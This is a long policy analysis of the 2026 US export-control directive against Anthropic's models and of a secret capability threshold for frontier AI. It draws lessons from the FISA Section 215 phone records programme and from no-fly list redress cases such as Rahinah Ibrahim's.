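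The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal grounds that Lutnick's letter cited. One is a section of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the concern a factual basis. But the regulation is about particular countries, and the letter applied it to every country, so a Canadian lawyer using Fable to review contracts needed a licence because of the risk that Chinese military intelligence might misuse it.

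The letter also relied on the "deemed export" rule. If an American engineer hands controlled source code to a Canadian colleague in California, the law treats this as an export to Canada even though nothing has crossed a border. The rule applies when someone "releases" technology or source code to a foreign person. Fable users send prompts and receive answers, but the model stays on servers that Anthropic controls. The dispute is over whether Anthropic releases technology or source code by letting a foreign person use the model this way.

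Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible" three days after the directive, before the letter was public. He thought its strength depended on which of three things the government was trying to control. The first is the model's weights, the billions of numbers that let anyone with enough computing power run a copy. He thought the framework fit weights best because they are the technology itself. But ordinary users never receive them, so a control on weights would mostly affect Anthropic's foreign staff, including some of the researchers who might fix the safeguards.

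The second possibility is that the model's answers count as controlled technology. The regulations define technology to include information necessary for developing or using controlled items, which include some hacking tools. An answer that helped someone build such a tool could therefore qualify, and Anthropic would clearly have released it to the user. Rozenshtein thinks this argument might work for dangerous answers. To extend it to a ban on all foreign use, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to stop those answers, and the two sides disagreed about whether they were.

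He is most doubtful about the third, access itself. Export controls have not traditionally applied to foreigners who use American software over the internet. In January the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend the controls to some of these uses, a bill that would have been unnecessary if Commerce already had the power. Mayer Brown adds that the bureau issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software in the cloud is not an export, and that all three were still on its website in June. A developer who looked up the rule on the morning of 12 June would therefore have concluded that it needed no licence.

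After Bloomberg published the letter, Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* tested these theories against the letter's wording. The letter named the two models but didn't specify any kind of answer, which counts against the second theory. On access, the essay cites a 2016 rule in which the bureau explained that merely potential access to technology is not a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. The essay also draws an analogy with ordinary software, where the regulations treat giving a foreigner source code, which a programmer can read, as a deemed export. They exclude object code, the version a computer runs, even though a determined engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source from it.

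The government would probably point to distillation, in which someone puts a huge number of questions to a model and trains a new model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused foreign laboratories of extracting its models' abilities this way. The essay answers that if the chance of reverse engineering doesn't make sharing object code a controlled release, the chance of distillation shouldn't make giving access to a model a controlled release. This argument seems a little hasty, since distillation has already happened and may be much easier than recovering source code. Even so, because distillation requires so many queries, it would better justify a limit on each user's queries than a ban on every foreign user.

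The directive worked despite these doubts. Anthropic obeyed within hours and then negotiated, and Commerce lifted the controls 18 days later, before any court had ruled. A customer sued, but the law firm HSF Kramer advises that companies in Anthropic's position may get a faster and better result by cooperating. Developers release new models every few weeks or months, so an order can determine whether a launch succeeds even if it would not survive court review.

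Commerce could have acted more openly. Mayer Brown points out that once the department knows which technical features concern it, it can publish a temporary control in a category of the export rules reserved for such cases, which would tell every developer what level of ability worries the government. Commerce sent a private letter instead, so the House members who questioned the directive on 18 June initially had to piece together its legal basis from public accounts and conversations with experts, according to their own letter (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

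### The argument that the government now licenses models

Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the Center for American Progress, thinks these events together amount to a licensing system, though none would alone. A licensing authority sets the standards a product must meet, decides who may use it early and determines when it can go on sale. He says the administration has now done all three. The June cases fit this reasonably well. Fable returned with a new classifier, Mythos returned for users on a government list, and GPT-5.6 was released to the public after further government testing.

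Conner says companies go along because the directive against Anthropic is "an implicit threat for all future frontier AI models". OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 two weeks after the directive, and he is certain it had taken note. The timing fits, but one of Axios' sources said OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before the directive, so fear cannot be the whole explanation. OpenAI's own explanation is more useful because it suggests the company thought officials could make a wider launch harder. It said it had accepted the limits as "the strongest path to broader availability".

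The two cases together are more persuasive than either alone. The administration had been fighting with Anthropic since February, so after 12 June one could think it was simply punishing the company. In *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) concluded from the news about OpenAI that Anthropic was not a special case. Dean Ball, who is on the other side of politics from Conner, cited both interventions when he made the same argument in his post for the Foundation for American Innovation.

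A voluntary programme can also become compulsory more slowly, according to lawyers. Ropes & Gray wrote in June that when most of an industry joins one, it tends to become a standard of care, meaning the level of caution expected of any responsible company. A developer that stays out may then face informal pressure or damage to its reputation, even if no official threatens it. Altman's "of course" suggests that taking part is already routine, at least for OpenAI.

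Conner allows that the government's action on Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. He worries about a power with no published rules. He imagines officials making the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaving out the Democratic National Committee, without anyone outside finding out. He has no evidence that anyone has tried this, but the order contains no criteria that would rule it out. He would have Congress give the president a temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure and review by the courts.

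### The case that the framework is still voluntary

The administration's best evidence that the framework is voluntary is the disclaimer at the end of Section 3 of the order. The White House official pointed to this clause when reporters asked about GPT-5.6. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, interprets the clause as ruling out an agency that would approve AI models as the Food and Drug Administration approves drugs, an idea then circulating in Washington. It adds that the same section lays the groundwork for such a system by providing for a test of when a model has become dangerous, which any licensing agency would need.

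The disclaimer is also narrow. It says that nothing "in this section" authorises a licensing requirement, so officials cannot use Section 3 to create one, but they keep their powers under other laws. Lutnick was therefore able to demand a licence from Anthropic under the export control statute ten days later without contradicting the order.

The order also attaches no penalty to declining review. A developer that never asks whether its model is covered, or that asks and then refuses to hand the model over, breaks no rule in the published text. The penalties Anthropic faced were for exporting without a licence. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) concludes that developers could apparently release a model over the government's objections, but that they know they might face legal and financial retaliation if they did.

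The June directive is weak evidence that the threshold has force. The classified benchmark was not due until 1 August, and the Brennan Center notes that the directive came before the testing process could have been in use. Officials acted on a report from Amazon about a gap in Fable's safeguards. The benchmark is supposed to measure what a model can do, not how easily users can get around its restrictions.

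The directive doesn't look like an informal version of a capability threshold either. Anthropic gave other models the same tasks, and all of them, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit that had caused the alarm. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that result, but if the result is right, the government stopped foreigners from using Fable for something they could still do with several other models. Rozenshtein reported that officials had no plans to put similar controls on models with comparable cyber abilities.

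GPT-5.6 comes closer, since a source said the request was made because of the model's capability. "Mythos-like" is a kind of threshold, but it was set by comparison with a product officials had already seen, and the classified threshold did not exist yet. OpenAI described June as an in-between period that would end once there was a repeatable process for releases. On that reading, the framework replaced the summer's improvised pressure with a more orderly process, and Astra's smoother launch shows it working. Conner could reply that OpenAI had learned to agree to officials' requests, which would explain the quiet September launch equally well.

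Anthropic's experience also complicates the idea that developers who submit to review will be left alone. The company had worked with the government for weeks before Fable's launch to test its safeguards, and it already had a testing partnership with CAISI, but these steps did not prevent the directive. By the administration's account, the government issued it because Anthropic refused a later request to pause or withdraw the model. This showed that refusing officials can harm a developer, but not quite that developers must submit to review.

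### Which kinds of force the events show

Developers are clearly under pressure. After talks with officials, OpenAI changed its launch date, its list of first customers and some unspecified features of its product or plans, and it said publicly that it disliked the arrangement. Because the company complied with a request, nobody knows what would have happened if it had refused.

Export control is the only power that officials have used to take models off the market, and they have used it once. It is reasonable to infer that other companies face the same threat, because the letter's reasoning would apply to any hosted model with foreign users, and Commerce didn't have to announce a rule or wait for comments before sending it. A developer could want to avoid such a letter even if it doubted that a court would uphold it. HSF Kramer concludes that the possibility of sudden controls "places significant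 risk around nonparticipation".

The government can also press developers through its power as a customer, but the evidence for this comes from a dispute that had nothing to do with reviewing models before release. The Defense Department's supply-chain designation of Anthropic in February came after the company refused to drop contract terms against using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Courts have disagreed about whether the designation was lawful. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June directive as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out, which suggests that at least one senior official saw the two as connected. Allies of the administration deny that the dispute played any part in the directive.

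No public evidence ties any of these pressures to the classified threshold. The claim that the threshold binds developers assumes that officials would use these powers against a company that refused review of a covered model, and that they would do so because of the NSA's finding. The Astra case is not a test of this assumption, because OpenAI agreed to the review. A better test would be whether officials punished a developer that declined review and released a powerful model anyway.

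Until that happens, the threshold probably matters most as a way for officials to identify which models deserve their attention. A developer that doesn't know the threshold can't tell whether its next release will attract that attention, or prepare for it. This uncertainty is a weaker constraint than a secret law with penalties, but it still gives a large company with foreign customers a reason to treat the framework as binding. A small developer that has never had a call from the White House has much less information to act on.

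## Whether secret interpretations stay close to the public law

A developer might assume that the secret threshold stays close to the public description in Executive Order 14409. The best evidence on whether such an assumption is safe comes from the FISA court's secret interpretation of Section 215 of the Patriot Act. Anyone can now compare that interpretation with the statute's public text because of a leak and later official releases.

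### From "relevant" to nearly every phone call

Section 215 let the FBI ask the court to order a business to hand over "any tangible things", including records. The FBI had to show reasonable grounds to believe that these were "relevant to an authorized investigation". The investigation had to be more than a "threat assessment", the FBI's name for an early inquiry that needs no specific facts. The court could order only what a grand jury or another court could have demanded. Most people who read the law in 2006 would probably have pictured agents collecting a suspect's phone bills.

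The NSA had been collecting Americans' phone records in bulk since late 2001, on the president's authority alone. The records included the numbers, times and lengths of calls but not what people said. In May 2006 the government asked the FISA court to approve the collection under Section 215. In its *Report on the Telephone Records Program* (2014), the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent, bipartisan agency within the executive branch, reconstructed the argument from the government's secret memorandum.

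The government assumed that terrorists' calls were among billions of others. The NSA could find them by starting with a suspicious number, listing every number in contact with it, and then doing the same for those numbers. This worked only if the agency already held the records in bulk. The government conceded that a "substantial portion" of the records would have nothing to do with terrorists, but argued that all of them were relevant "because the success of this investigative tool depends on bulk collection".

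A record is normally relevant to an investigation because of the people or events it concerns, but under this argument it was relevant because a search method needed a very large collection of records. The government also asked the court to defer to the executive's judgement about threats, and it relied heavily on a 2004 ruling that had allowed bulk collection of internet records under a different provision. That ruling was also secret, so the new secret interpretation rested mainly on an earlier one. The internet programme was narrower, since the NSA took records only from channels relatively likely to carry messages of interest. The memorandum did not discuss whether that difference mattered.

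It also left out other problems. Section 215 provided for the FBI, not the NSA, to receive the records. It did not clearly allow the court to order companies to deliver records of future calls each day. A separate statute barred phone companies from giving customer records to the government except in listed circumstances, which did not include Section 215 orders. The government did not raise that statute with the court until late 2008. An opposing lawyer would probably have raised all of these problems in the first week, but none took part. The court's own legal staff look for flaws in the government's applications, but they don't argue against them.

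Judge Malcolm Howard signed the order on 24 May 2006, the day after the date on the memorandum. The ten-page order consisted mostly of rules for handling the records, and it stated that the application met the statute's requirements without explaining why. The court then renewed the programme roughly every 90 days. No judge explained in writing why the government's reading should be accepted until Claire Eagan did so on 29 August 2013, more than seven years later, when the programme was already front-page news.

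Former FISA court judges told the Oversight Board that they had been comfortable hearing only from the government when it wanted to watch a particular person, but that opposing views would have helped them a great deal when it wanted to start a new programme. This distinction seems right, because a request about one suspect mostly raises questions of fact, whereas a new programme often depends on what a statute means, and the government's lawyers have a stake in the answer.

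### The violations Judge Walton found

Howard's order did seriously limit searches of the stored records, which had to start from a number for which the NSA had a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" of a link to terrorism. In January 2009 Justice Department lawyers learned that the agency had been breaking this rule every day since the programme came under the court's supervision. An automated "alert list" compared incoming phone records with numbers that interested the NSA's analysts. In mid-January the list held 17,835 numbers, of which 1,935, or about 11 per cent, had met the standard.

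The NSA said it had understood the rule to cover only "archived" data, and that it checked records against the alert list before archiving them. Judge Reggie Walton wrote that this "strains credulity" and would make compliance with the rule "merely optional". The agency had interpreted a secret order much as the government had interpreted the statute, by finding a meaning that let it search more.

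Other failures were more ordinary. Over five days in 2008, 31 analysts searched the database without realising it, and that winter two analysts searched it using 280 foreign phone numbers that nobody had checked against the standard. General Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, told the court that no single person had fully understood the system's technical design.

Walton wrote in March 2009 that he no longer had confidence in the government's efforts to make its staff comply. He let the collection continue because officials had repeatedly told the court that it was vital to national security, but he required the NSA to get the court's approval for each number it wanted to search. In September he gave that decision back to the agency.

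The secret system was fairly good at dealing with breaches of the rule once somebody noticed them, but for seven years it did not seriously test whether the rule itself was lawful. The Justice Department reported the violations promptly, and Judge Walton was willing to be harsh with the government even though he heard only from its side. The Oversight Board found no evidence of bad faith. The NSA reviewed the 275 intelligence reports it had issued from the records and found none that came from searching an unapproved number. But Walton was enforcing the 2006 order, and he took it as settled that the programme satisfied Section 215.

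### What Congress could do before the leak

Some members of Congress knew about the reading and objected. In July 2008 Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator from Oregon who sits on the intelligence committee, asked a federal advisory board to review key FISA court opinions for release. *Wyden Seeks Declassification of FISA Court Opinions* (2008), published by his office, quotes him as arguing that Congress could not evaluate surveillance law without understanding how the court read it. According to a Wired report relayed by Common Dreams (2012), he and Senator Mark Udall urged the Obama administration in March 2012 to release secret rulings that they said gave the government wider powers under the Patriot Act than Congress had intended. The two senators could warn the public that a secret reading existed but could not disclose its content.

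Congress renewed Section 215 in 2010 and 2011 while this was going on. Before the 2010 vote, the executive branch provided a classified paper on the programme that all members could read, but only in a secure room and within a limited time. They could not bring staff or discuss it with them afterwards. In 2011 the Senate Intelligence Committee again shared a paper with other senators, but its House counterpart did not share one with other representatives, so most of them voted without any official account of how the government was using the law.

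On 5 June 2013 the Guardian published a FISA court order that Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had leaked. It required a Verizon company to give the NSA records of all its customers' calls, including local ones. The government confirmed the programme and within weeks published a legal defence of it.

### The reading after disclosure

Several judges accepted the reading in public rulings or in opinions they knew the public would see. Eagan's opinion approved it, and another FISA court judge, Mary McLaughlin, adopted and extended her reasoning that October. In December 2013, according to EFF, a digital rights group, a federal district judge in New York also ruled for the government in a suit by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). The New York ruling is the best evidence for the defence, because that judge had heard lawyers argue against the programme and still thought it lawful, whereas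 Eagan and McLaughlin were reviewing something their own court had approved dozens of times.

The Oversight Board disagreed in January 2014. Its majority concluded that Section 215 did not authorise the programme, because the records had no connection to any specific investigation when the NSA obtained them and because calling all of them "relevant" left the word without limits. The majority also relied on the points about the FBI and future records that the 2006 memorandum had passed over. It found that the programme violated the separate statute on customer records as well. The board split three to two, according to ABA Journal's *NSA phone records collection program is illegal and ineffective*. Dice (2014) reported that a White House spokeswoman said the administration disagreed with the legal analysis.

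The board's findings on usefulness were at least as damaging. Even with access to classified material, it could not identify a single investigation of a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference. In seven years the programme had arguably helped to identify one unknown terrorism suspect, who was not planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway. Walton had let the collection continue largely because officials said it was vital. Because the programme was secret, nobody outside could challenge the legal argument or ask officials for examples to support their claim.

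The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the government's reading in May 2015. Judge Gerard Lynch (2015), in *American Civil Liberties Union v. Clapper*, wrote that something can be relevant only to a particular subject, and that the government had not named the investigation to which everyone's phone records were relevant. The government was in effect treating all counterterrorism work as a single investigation. Congress had also excluded threat assessments, even though they at least start with a reason to look into something, while the NSA was storing records before it had any inquiry in mind.

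The government compared its orders with grand jury subpoenas, which can be very broad. One of the broadest examples it cited had required Western Union to produce money order applications above $1,000 from its main agent in Kansas City over more than two years. Lynch noted that this subpoena included hundreds of innocent customers but covered one agent and a fixed period, whereas the phone orders covered everyone and had no foreseeable end. He added that the government's argument would apply equally to everyone's financial records, medical records and email.

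Government lawyers also argued that Congress had approved the reading by renewing Section 215 without changing it. US courts sometimes presume this when lawmakers leave a well-known interpretation alone. Lynch refused to presume it here, because the public and many members of Congress had not known about the programme. Silence from Congress is much weaker evidence of consent when an interpretation is secret, because people who would dislike it don't know to complain to their representatives.

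The court did not order the NSA to stop, since Section 215 was due to expire within weeks and Congress was already debating a replacement. In a separate opinion in *ACLU, et al. v. Clapper, et al*, Judge Robert Sack pointed out that Congress could overrule the decision by passing a new statute, because the court had interpreted a law, not the Constitution. Congress publicly chose to end the programme instead.

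The reading was far from what an ordinary reader would have found in the statute, and it did not last long once it became public. Still, it would be unfair to call it absurd, since judges and board members disagreed about it. The Oversight Board concluded that the government should not base a continuing programme affecting Americans' rights on an interpretation that "is not apparent from a natural reading of the text". A government could meet that standard and still keep its targets and methods secret.

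### The 2015 reforms

Congress passed the USA Freedom Act in June 2015. The surveillance blog emptywheel noted that the law kept the word "relevant" but put limits around it. The law also ended bulk collection after a 180-day transition. The ACLU reports that the FISA court let the NSA restart the programme for that period, even though the Second Circuit had just found it unlawful.

The Act also requires the executive branch to review every opinion that contains a significant interpretation of law and release as much of the opinion as it can. When a case raises a new or significant legal question, the court must appoint an outside lawyer with a security clearance unless a judge decides that an appointment is not appropriate. The Oversight Board had recommended something similar, a panel of "Special Advocates" whom judges could call on.

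These changes have made a difference. In 2018 a FISA court judge heard from outside lawyers and then ruled that the FBI's procedures for searching intercepted messages violated a statute, because the FBI did not keep separate records of its searches for Americans. A review court agreed the next year, and the government published both opinions. The FISA court has also read surveillance powers narrowly, which led Congress to widen the definition of a communications provider in 2024.

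Publication has probably affected the FBI's behaviour as well. Its reported searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), from the volunteer news site anoni.net. Congress wrote the FBI's approval procedures into law during that period, after years of published opinions about improper searches. But the totals depend on what the FBI counts as a search, and officials have disagreed about that.

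The duty to release opinions did not clearly apply to those issued before 2015. The ACLU filed motions asking the FISA court to publish its older opinions on important legal questions, including those from the years after the September 2001 attacks, when the court first approved bulk collection. The FISA court and its review court decided they had no jurisdiction over these requests, and the Supreme Court declined to take the case. *Wyden Renews Call to End Secret Law*, from Senator Wyden's office, quotes him calling this a "deeply troubling" judgment that the public had no right to the rulings. The government has voluntarily published some of the older opinions, but outsiders cannot tell how many other interpretations like the one from 2006 remain unpublished.

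### The opinion missing in 2026

Until this year, the government complied with its duty to release new opinions. The duty matters most for Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, under which American companies must hand over the messages of foreigners abroad, including those they exchange with Americans. The FISA court reviews the programme annually. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence announced the release of the court's March 2025 opinion that September, 178 days after the court issued it and within the legal limit of 180 days (ODNI, 2025).

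On 17 March 2026 the court approved the programme for another year in an opinion that is still secret. The court found serious problems with the tools that agencies use to filter their searches, according to *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* (Baratta, 2026). The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, describes an FBI tool of this kind, a menu that let agents narrow their results to particular people, some of whom might be Americans. Officials did not at first regard the narrowing as a separate search, but the Justice Department has since concluded that they should have. The mistake resembles the NSA's old argument about "archived" data. In both cases an agency had rules for searching and decided that one way of searching fell outside them.

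Senators wanted the opinion published before they voted on renewing Section 702, which was about to expire. Nextgov/FCW's *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal* (2026) reported that the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee, one from each party, asked for its release within 15 days. The administration ignored the request, according to Senator Wyden's office. In June, Wyden could only urge his colleagues to read his classified letter about the opinion in a secure room. Wyden (2026) also used the public version to argue for a warrant requirement.

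The statute lapsed on 12 June, but the law lets collection continue until the court's approval runs out, on 17 March 2027 by the Brennan Center's calculation. An unpublished opinion is therefore the main legal document behind a programme that had an estimated 349,823 targets last year. The 180-day deadline passed on 13 September. Laperruque (2026) argued in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* that the administration was breaking the law to hide its own misconduct. On 24 November EPIC, a privacy group, sued for the opinion under the Freedom of Information Act. Sledge (2026) reported in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that senior Democrats were pressing for renewal before the new Congress arrives. Members may therefore vote again before the public can read the opinion.

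Wyden also told the Senate in April that several administrations had relied on another secret interpretation of Section 702 that affects Americans' privacy, according to the Congressional Record (2026). Nobody without a clearance can judge whether he is right to worry, but he gave a similar warning about Section 215 and was right.

### How far the comparison reaches

Like the FISA court's reading, the AI threshold gives a secret meaning to a public phrase, and in both cases the meaning comes from officials of the government that will use the power. If the NSA added tasks that measured general programming skill instead of hacking, the rule would cover many more models without any change to the text of the order. A developer might find that more of its models counted as "covered", but it couldn't easily tell whether the models had improved or the test had changed.

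It would be harder to show that a classified threshold had departed from the public law than it was with Section 215. That section's phrase "relevant to an authorized investigation" had a history in other statutes and in disputes over subpoenas, which Lynch could compare with the government's interpretation. The order lets officials decide what "covered frontier model" means, so almost any test of cyber capability would fit. Section 215 is a better guide to what might happen to the order's firmer limits, such as its disclaimer about licensing. Officials could come to treat a finding that a model is covered as a reason to forbid its release, and argue in a secret memo that this isn't licensing.

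Developers are in a better position than phone customers were, because they know the benchmark exists and can ask about their own models. The thresholds also don't put the privacy of nearly every American at stake, as the phone programme did. But the phone programme had much more supervision. Judges had to approve it every 90 days, officials described it to them under oath, and the Justice Department reported violations. The published AI order gives no judge a role and sets no date for releasing old thresholds. If the NSA misapplied its own test for three years, an inspector general or a congressional committee might find out, but nobody would be responsible for demanding an explanation, as Walton was.

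A benchmark score may be no harder to stretch than a word like "relevant". In the phone programme, the NSA got around the standard of suspicion without loosening it, by deciding that it didn't apply to records on their way into the archive. Officials running an AI benchmark have to decide whether to test a model with its safeguards switched on, how many attempts to allow it and which hacking tools to give it. Any of these choices could move a model across the threshold without changing the threshold itself.

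## Whether people can correct errors under hidden criteria

A developer that suspected officials had made one of these choices badly, or had recorded the wrong score, would want the finding corrected. De Mooy thinks an appeal is of little use to someone who doesn't know the reasons for the decision, and the US no-fly list provides two decades of evidence on that point. People on the list have complained to a government office and sued in federal court, usually without seeing the evidence against them and, until 2014, without seeing the full rules.

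### How a name reaches the list

The no-fly list is part of the federal terrorist watchlist, which the FBI runs through its Threat Screening Center. An intelligence or law enforcement agency first nominates someone, according to *Terrorist Watchlist* (2025), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO. Nominations with a suspected link to international terrorism go through the National Counterterrorism Center, which keeps the classified evidence in a separate database. The FBI handles purely domestic cases. The screening center makes the final decision and passes the name to the agencies that check airline passengers, visa applicants and people crossing the border, but nobody notifies the person.

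To be on the watchlist, a person must normally meet a "reasonable suspicion" standard, which means officials must know or reasonably suspect that the person is engaged in terrorism, has been or intends to be, or is helping or preparing for it. To be on the no-fly list, the person must also pose a threat of committing terrorism against an aircraft, the American homeland or a US government facility abroad, or of carrying out some other violent act of terrorism that they are capable of. Police also use "reasonable suspicion" for street stops, but the executive branch adopted the watchlist standard for itself, and from 2004 to 2007 each agency used its own standard.

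The detailed rules are in the National Counterterrorism Center's *March 2013 Watchlisting Guidance* (2013). The government never classified the document but marked it for official use only and kept it from the public. In July 2014 The Intercept published all 166 pages, which came from a source in the intelligence community (Common Dreams, 2014). The Guidance told agencies not to act on "unfounded suspicion or hunches", but according to the South China Morning Post, it also told them that "concrete facts are not necessary".

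ACLU's *What's Wrong With the Government's Rules for Watchlisting* criticised the rules for being vague, full of exceptions, and allowing officials to list someone on uncorroborated information. GAO's report confirms at least one large exception, which lets officials list people who don't meet the reasonable suspicion standard but have connections to someone who does, mainly so that immigration officers can screen them.

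The leak made this argument possible, but the government kept some criteria secret afterward. In 2025 GAO still left out the criteria for the "selectee" list, whose members get extra screening at airports, because agencies considered them sensitive. The leaked Guidance has a section on those criteria, so the public can read the 2013 version but not the current one.

### The wrong boxes on Rahinah Ibrahim's form

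Even someone who had read the whole Guidance might not have found the mistake that put Rahinah Ibrahim on the no-fly list. The fullest account of her case is Judge William Alsup's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Order for Relief* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2014).

Ibrahim, a Malaysian citizen, was finishing a doctorate at Stanford when an FBI agent, Kevin Kelley, nominated her to the watchlist in November 2004. The form required agents to tick the lists on which a person should *not* appear, a design that an expert witness for Ibrahim called rather odd in Just Security. Kelley ticked the boxes the other way round and put her on the no-fly list, which he had meant to keep her off.

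On 2 January 2005 Ibrahim went to San Francisco airport to fly to a conference in Hawaii. She had asked for a wheelchair because she was recovering from surgery. Police handcuffed her in front of her 14-year-old daughter and held her for about two hours. An official then told her that her name was off the no-fly list, and she flew the next day.

Four weeks later the State Department revoked Ibrahim's student visa. An official there had complained that a stack of pending revocations, including hers, had "virtually no derogatory information". The department didn't have time to ask each FBI agent why he had opened an investigation, so it treated the existence of an investigation as enough reason to revoke a visa. A colleague explained that the idea was to "revoke first and resolve the issues later". When Ibrahim tried to return in March to see a seriously ill thesis adviser, she could not board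 her flight.

She filed a complaint that month. About a year later, she was told that officials had changed her records "where it has been determined that a correction to records is warranted". She couldn't tell from the reply whether she had been on a list or whether anyone had found or corrected a mistake.

The complaints process was unlikely to find Kelley's mistake. The screening centre's staff reviewed existing records and did no fieldwork, and his form looked like any other. To find the mistake, somebody had to show Kelley the form and ask him what he had meant. Ibrahim's lawyers did so when they questioned him under oath, eight years after he had filled it in, and he learned of his mistake only then.

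Getting that far took most of those eight years. Ibrahim sued in January 2006. Judges dismissed much of her case twice, once ruling that she had sued in the wrong court and once that a foreigner who had left the country could not sue over future travel. An appeals court partly reversed both rulings. The government then invoked three kinds of privilege to withhold documents. A later appeals court opinion, reprinted in a Justice Department filing, describes "stubborn opposition at every turn". In April 2013 Attorney General Eric Holder swore that disclosure "could reasonably be expected to cause significant harm to national security", according to The Intercept (2014).

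The trial lasted five days in December 2013, and Alsup had to send the press and public out of the courtroom at least ten times. Ibrahim had planned to call her eldest daughter, an American citizen, as a witness, but the daughter missed the trial because another government error kept her off her flight. By then the government had conceded that Ibrahim was not a threat and never had been. Alsup ruled that due process entitled Ibrahim to a correction. He ordered the agencies to trace the 2004 mistake through every database that might have copied it, and to swear that they had done so.

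The ticked boxes did not cause the whole ordeal, although The Intercept blamed them for all of it. Kelley had always meant to put her on the wider watchlist, and the State Department revoked her visa because the FBI was interested in her. Alsup found only that she could reasonably suspect a connection between the form and her later troubles. He also upheld the refusal of a new visa, for reasons that remained secret, so she still could not visit the United States after winning her case.

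A less redacted version of the ruling, released that spring, revealed that officials had put her back on the watchlist in 2009 under a secret exception to the reasonable suspicion standard, three years after deciding that she did not meet it. Alsup allowed this because the standard was only an internal guideline. He wrote that the executive could make exceptions to it, "even if the exception is cloaked in state secrets". A person in her position could know the published standard, prove that she didn't meet it and still remain on the list.

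### How often the FBI broke its own rules

Kelley's mistake was unusual, but ordinary carelessness was common. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *The Federal Bureau of Investigation's Terrorist Watchlist Nomination Practices* (2009) examined 216 terrorism investigations that three FBI field offices had opened or closed between late 2005 and early 2008.

In 15 per cent of the cases the auditors reviewed, the FBI failed to nominate people for the watchlist when its own policy required it. It was late with 78 per cent of the first nominations they checked. When agents learned something new about a listed person, such as a passport number, they failed to update the record 67 per cent of the time. Incomplete records make it easier to mistake an innocent person for someone on the list. After closing a case, the FBI was late in removing the person's name 72 per cent of the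 time, and in 8 per cent of closed cases it didn't remove the name at all.

The auditors also obtained a list of all 68,669 identities that the FBI had contributed to the watchlist. About 35 per cent had no link to a current terrorism case. Many belonged to people the FBI had rightly listed but should have removed when it closed the case, and one former suspect had stayed on the list for nearly five years.

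A second audit, in March 2014, found some improvement. The FBI had nominated everyone it should have in the cases auditors checked, Courthouse News Service reported. But for people who were not under investigation, the FBI typically took 44 business days to add a name and about 78 days to remove one after deciding the person was no longer a threat.

These figures describe the whole watchlist, and the 2009 sample came from only Los Angeles, Miami and Minneapolis. The auditors checked whether agents had followed FBI policy, not whether the people listed were dangerous, which is much harder to find out. Still, they found these problems by reading the files, and hardly any of the people concerned could have reported them.

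GAO has more recent figures from the complaints office, the Department of Homeland Security's Traveler Redress Inquiry Program. Citizens and permanent residents made about 20,000 complaints between December 2021 and September 2023, of which only 289 concerned the watchlist. In 21 of those, officials had confused the traveller with someone else. The other 268 came from people who were on the list, and officials removed 88 of them, about a third.

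A removal doesn't prove that the original listing was wrong, since new information may have come in or the person may have cut ties with a suspect. People with good reason to think they are innocent may also be more likely to complain. But if a third of complaints lead to removal, complaining is worthwhile even for someone who can't see the evidence, so De Mooy's claim is too strong as a general rule. Such a complaint can prompt officials to review the file, which is enough when they can tell from it that the listing is out of date. A review couldn't help Ibrahim, because nothing in her file looked wrong.

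### The case for withholding reasons

The government will generally neither confirm nor deny that someone is on the watchlist. Its explanation, as GAO reports it, is that disclosure could reveal how investigators identified a suspect, who could then change his behaviour, avoid detection or destroy evidence. Alsup accepted much of this. He wrote that warning everyone before listing them "would aid terrorists in their plans to bomb and kill Americans", and he compared the watchlist to a secret investigation of organised crime.

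But he thought the balance changed once the government had acted against somebody. A traveller who has been stopped at the gate probably suspects already that she is on a list, so confirming it reveals little. The reasons for listing her are more sensitive, because if they mention a conversation that only three people heard, she can work out who reported it.

In a footnote, Alsup suggested two compromises for harder cases than Ibrahim's. Officials could give the person a general summary, or agents could interview the person and raise their concerns without revealing the details. He admitted that even this might sometimes disclose too much. In Ibrahim's case, he said, revealing the mistake had not exposed any worthwhile source or method. He rejected most of the government's other privilege claims but upheld its state secrets claim for nearly all the classified documents, so the case doesn't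 show that the government invoked state secrets only to hide a clerical error.

### What courts have required since 2014

Five months after Alsup's ruling, Anna Brown, a federal judge in Oregon, decided a broader case, *Latif v. Holder*. The plaintiffs were thirteen Americans who had been unable to board flights and had received letters as uninformative as Ibrahim's. Brown held that the complaints process violated the constitutional right to due process because officials were applying a low standard, reasonable suspicion, to a one-sided record that the traveller could not correct or explain. She told the government to design a new process and suggested unclassified summaries of the reasons, or disclosure to lawyers with security clearances.

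Under a procedure adopted in 2015, the government now tells citizens and permanent residents whether they are on the no-fly list, as the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Mislabeled as a Threat* notes. A person who has complained after an airline refused to board her can ask for the reasons and receives an unclassified summary where officials think it possible. She can respond with her own evidence, and the head of the Transportation Security Administration makes the final decision. The procedure does not cover foreigners such as Ibrahim or Americans on other parts of the watchlist.

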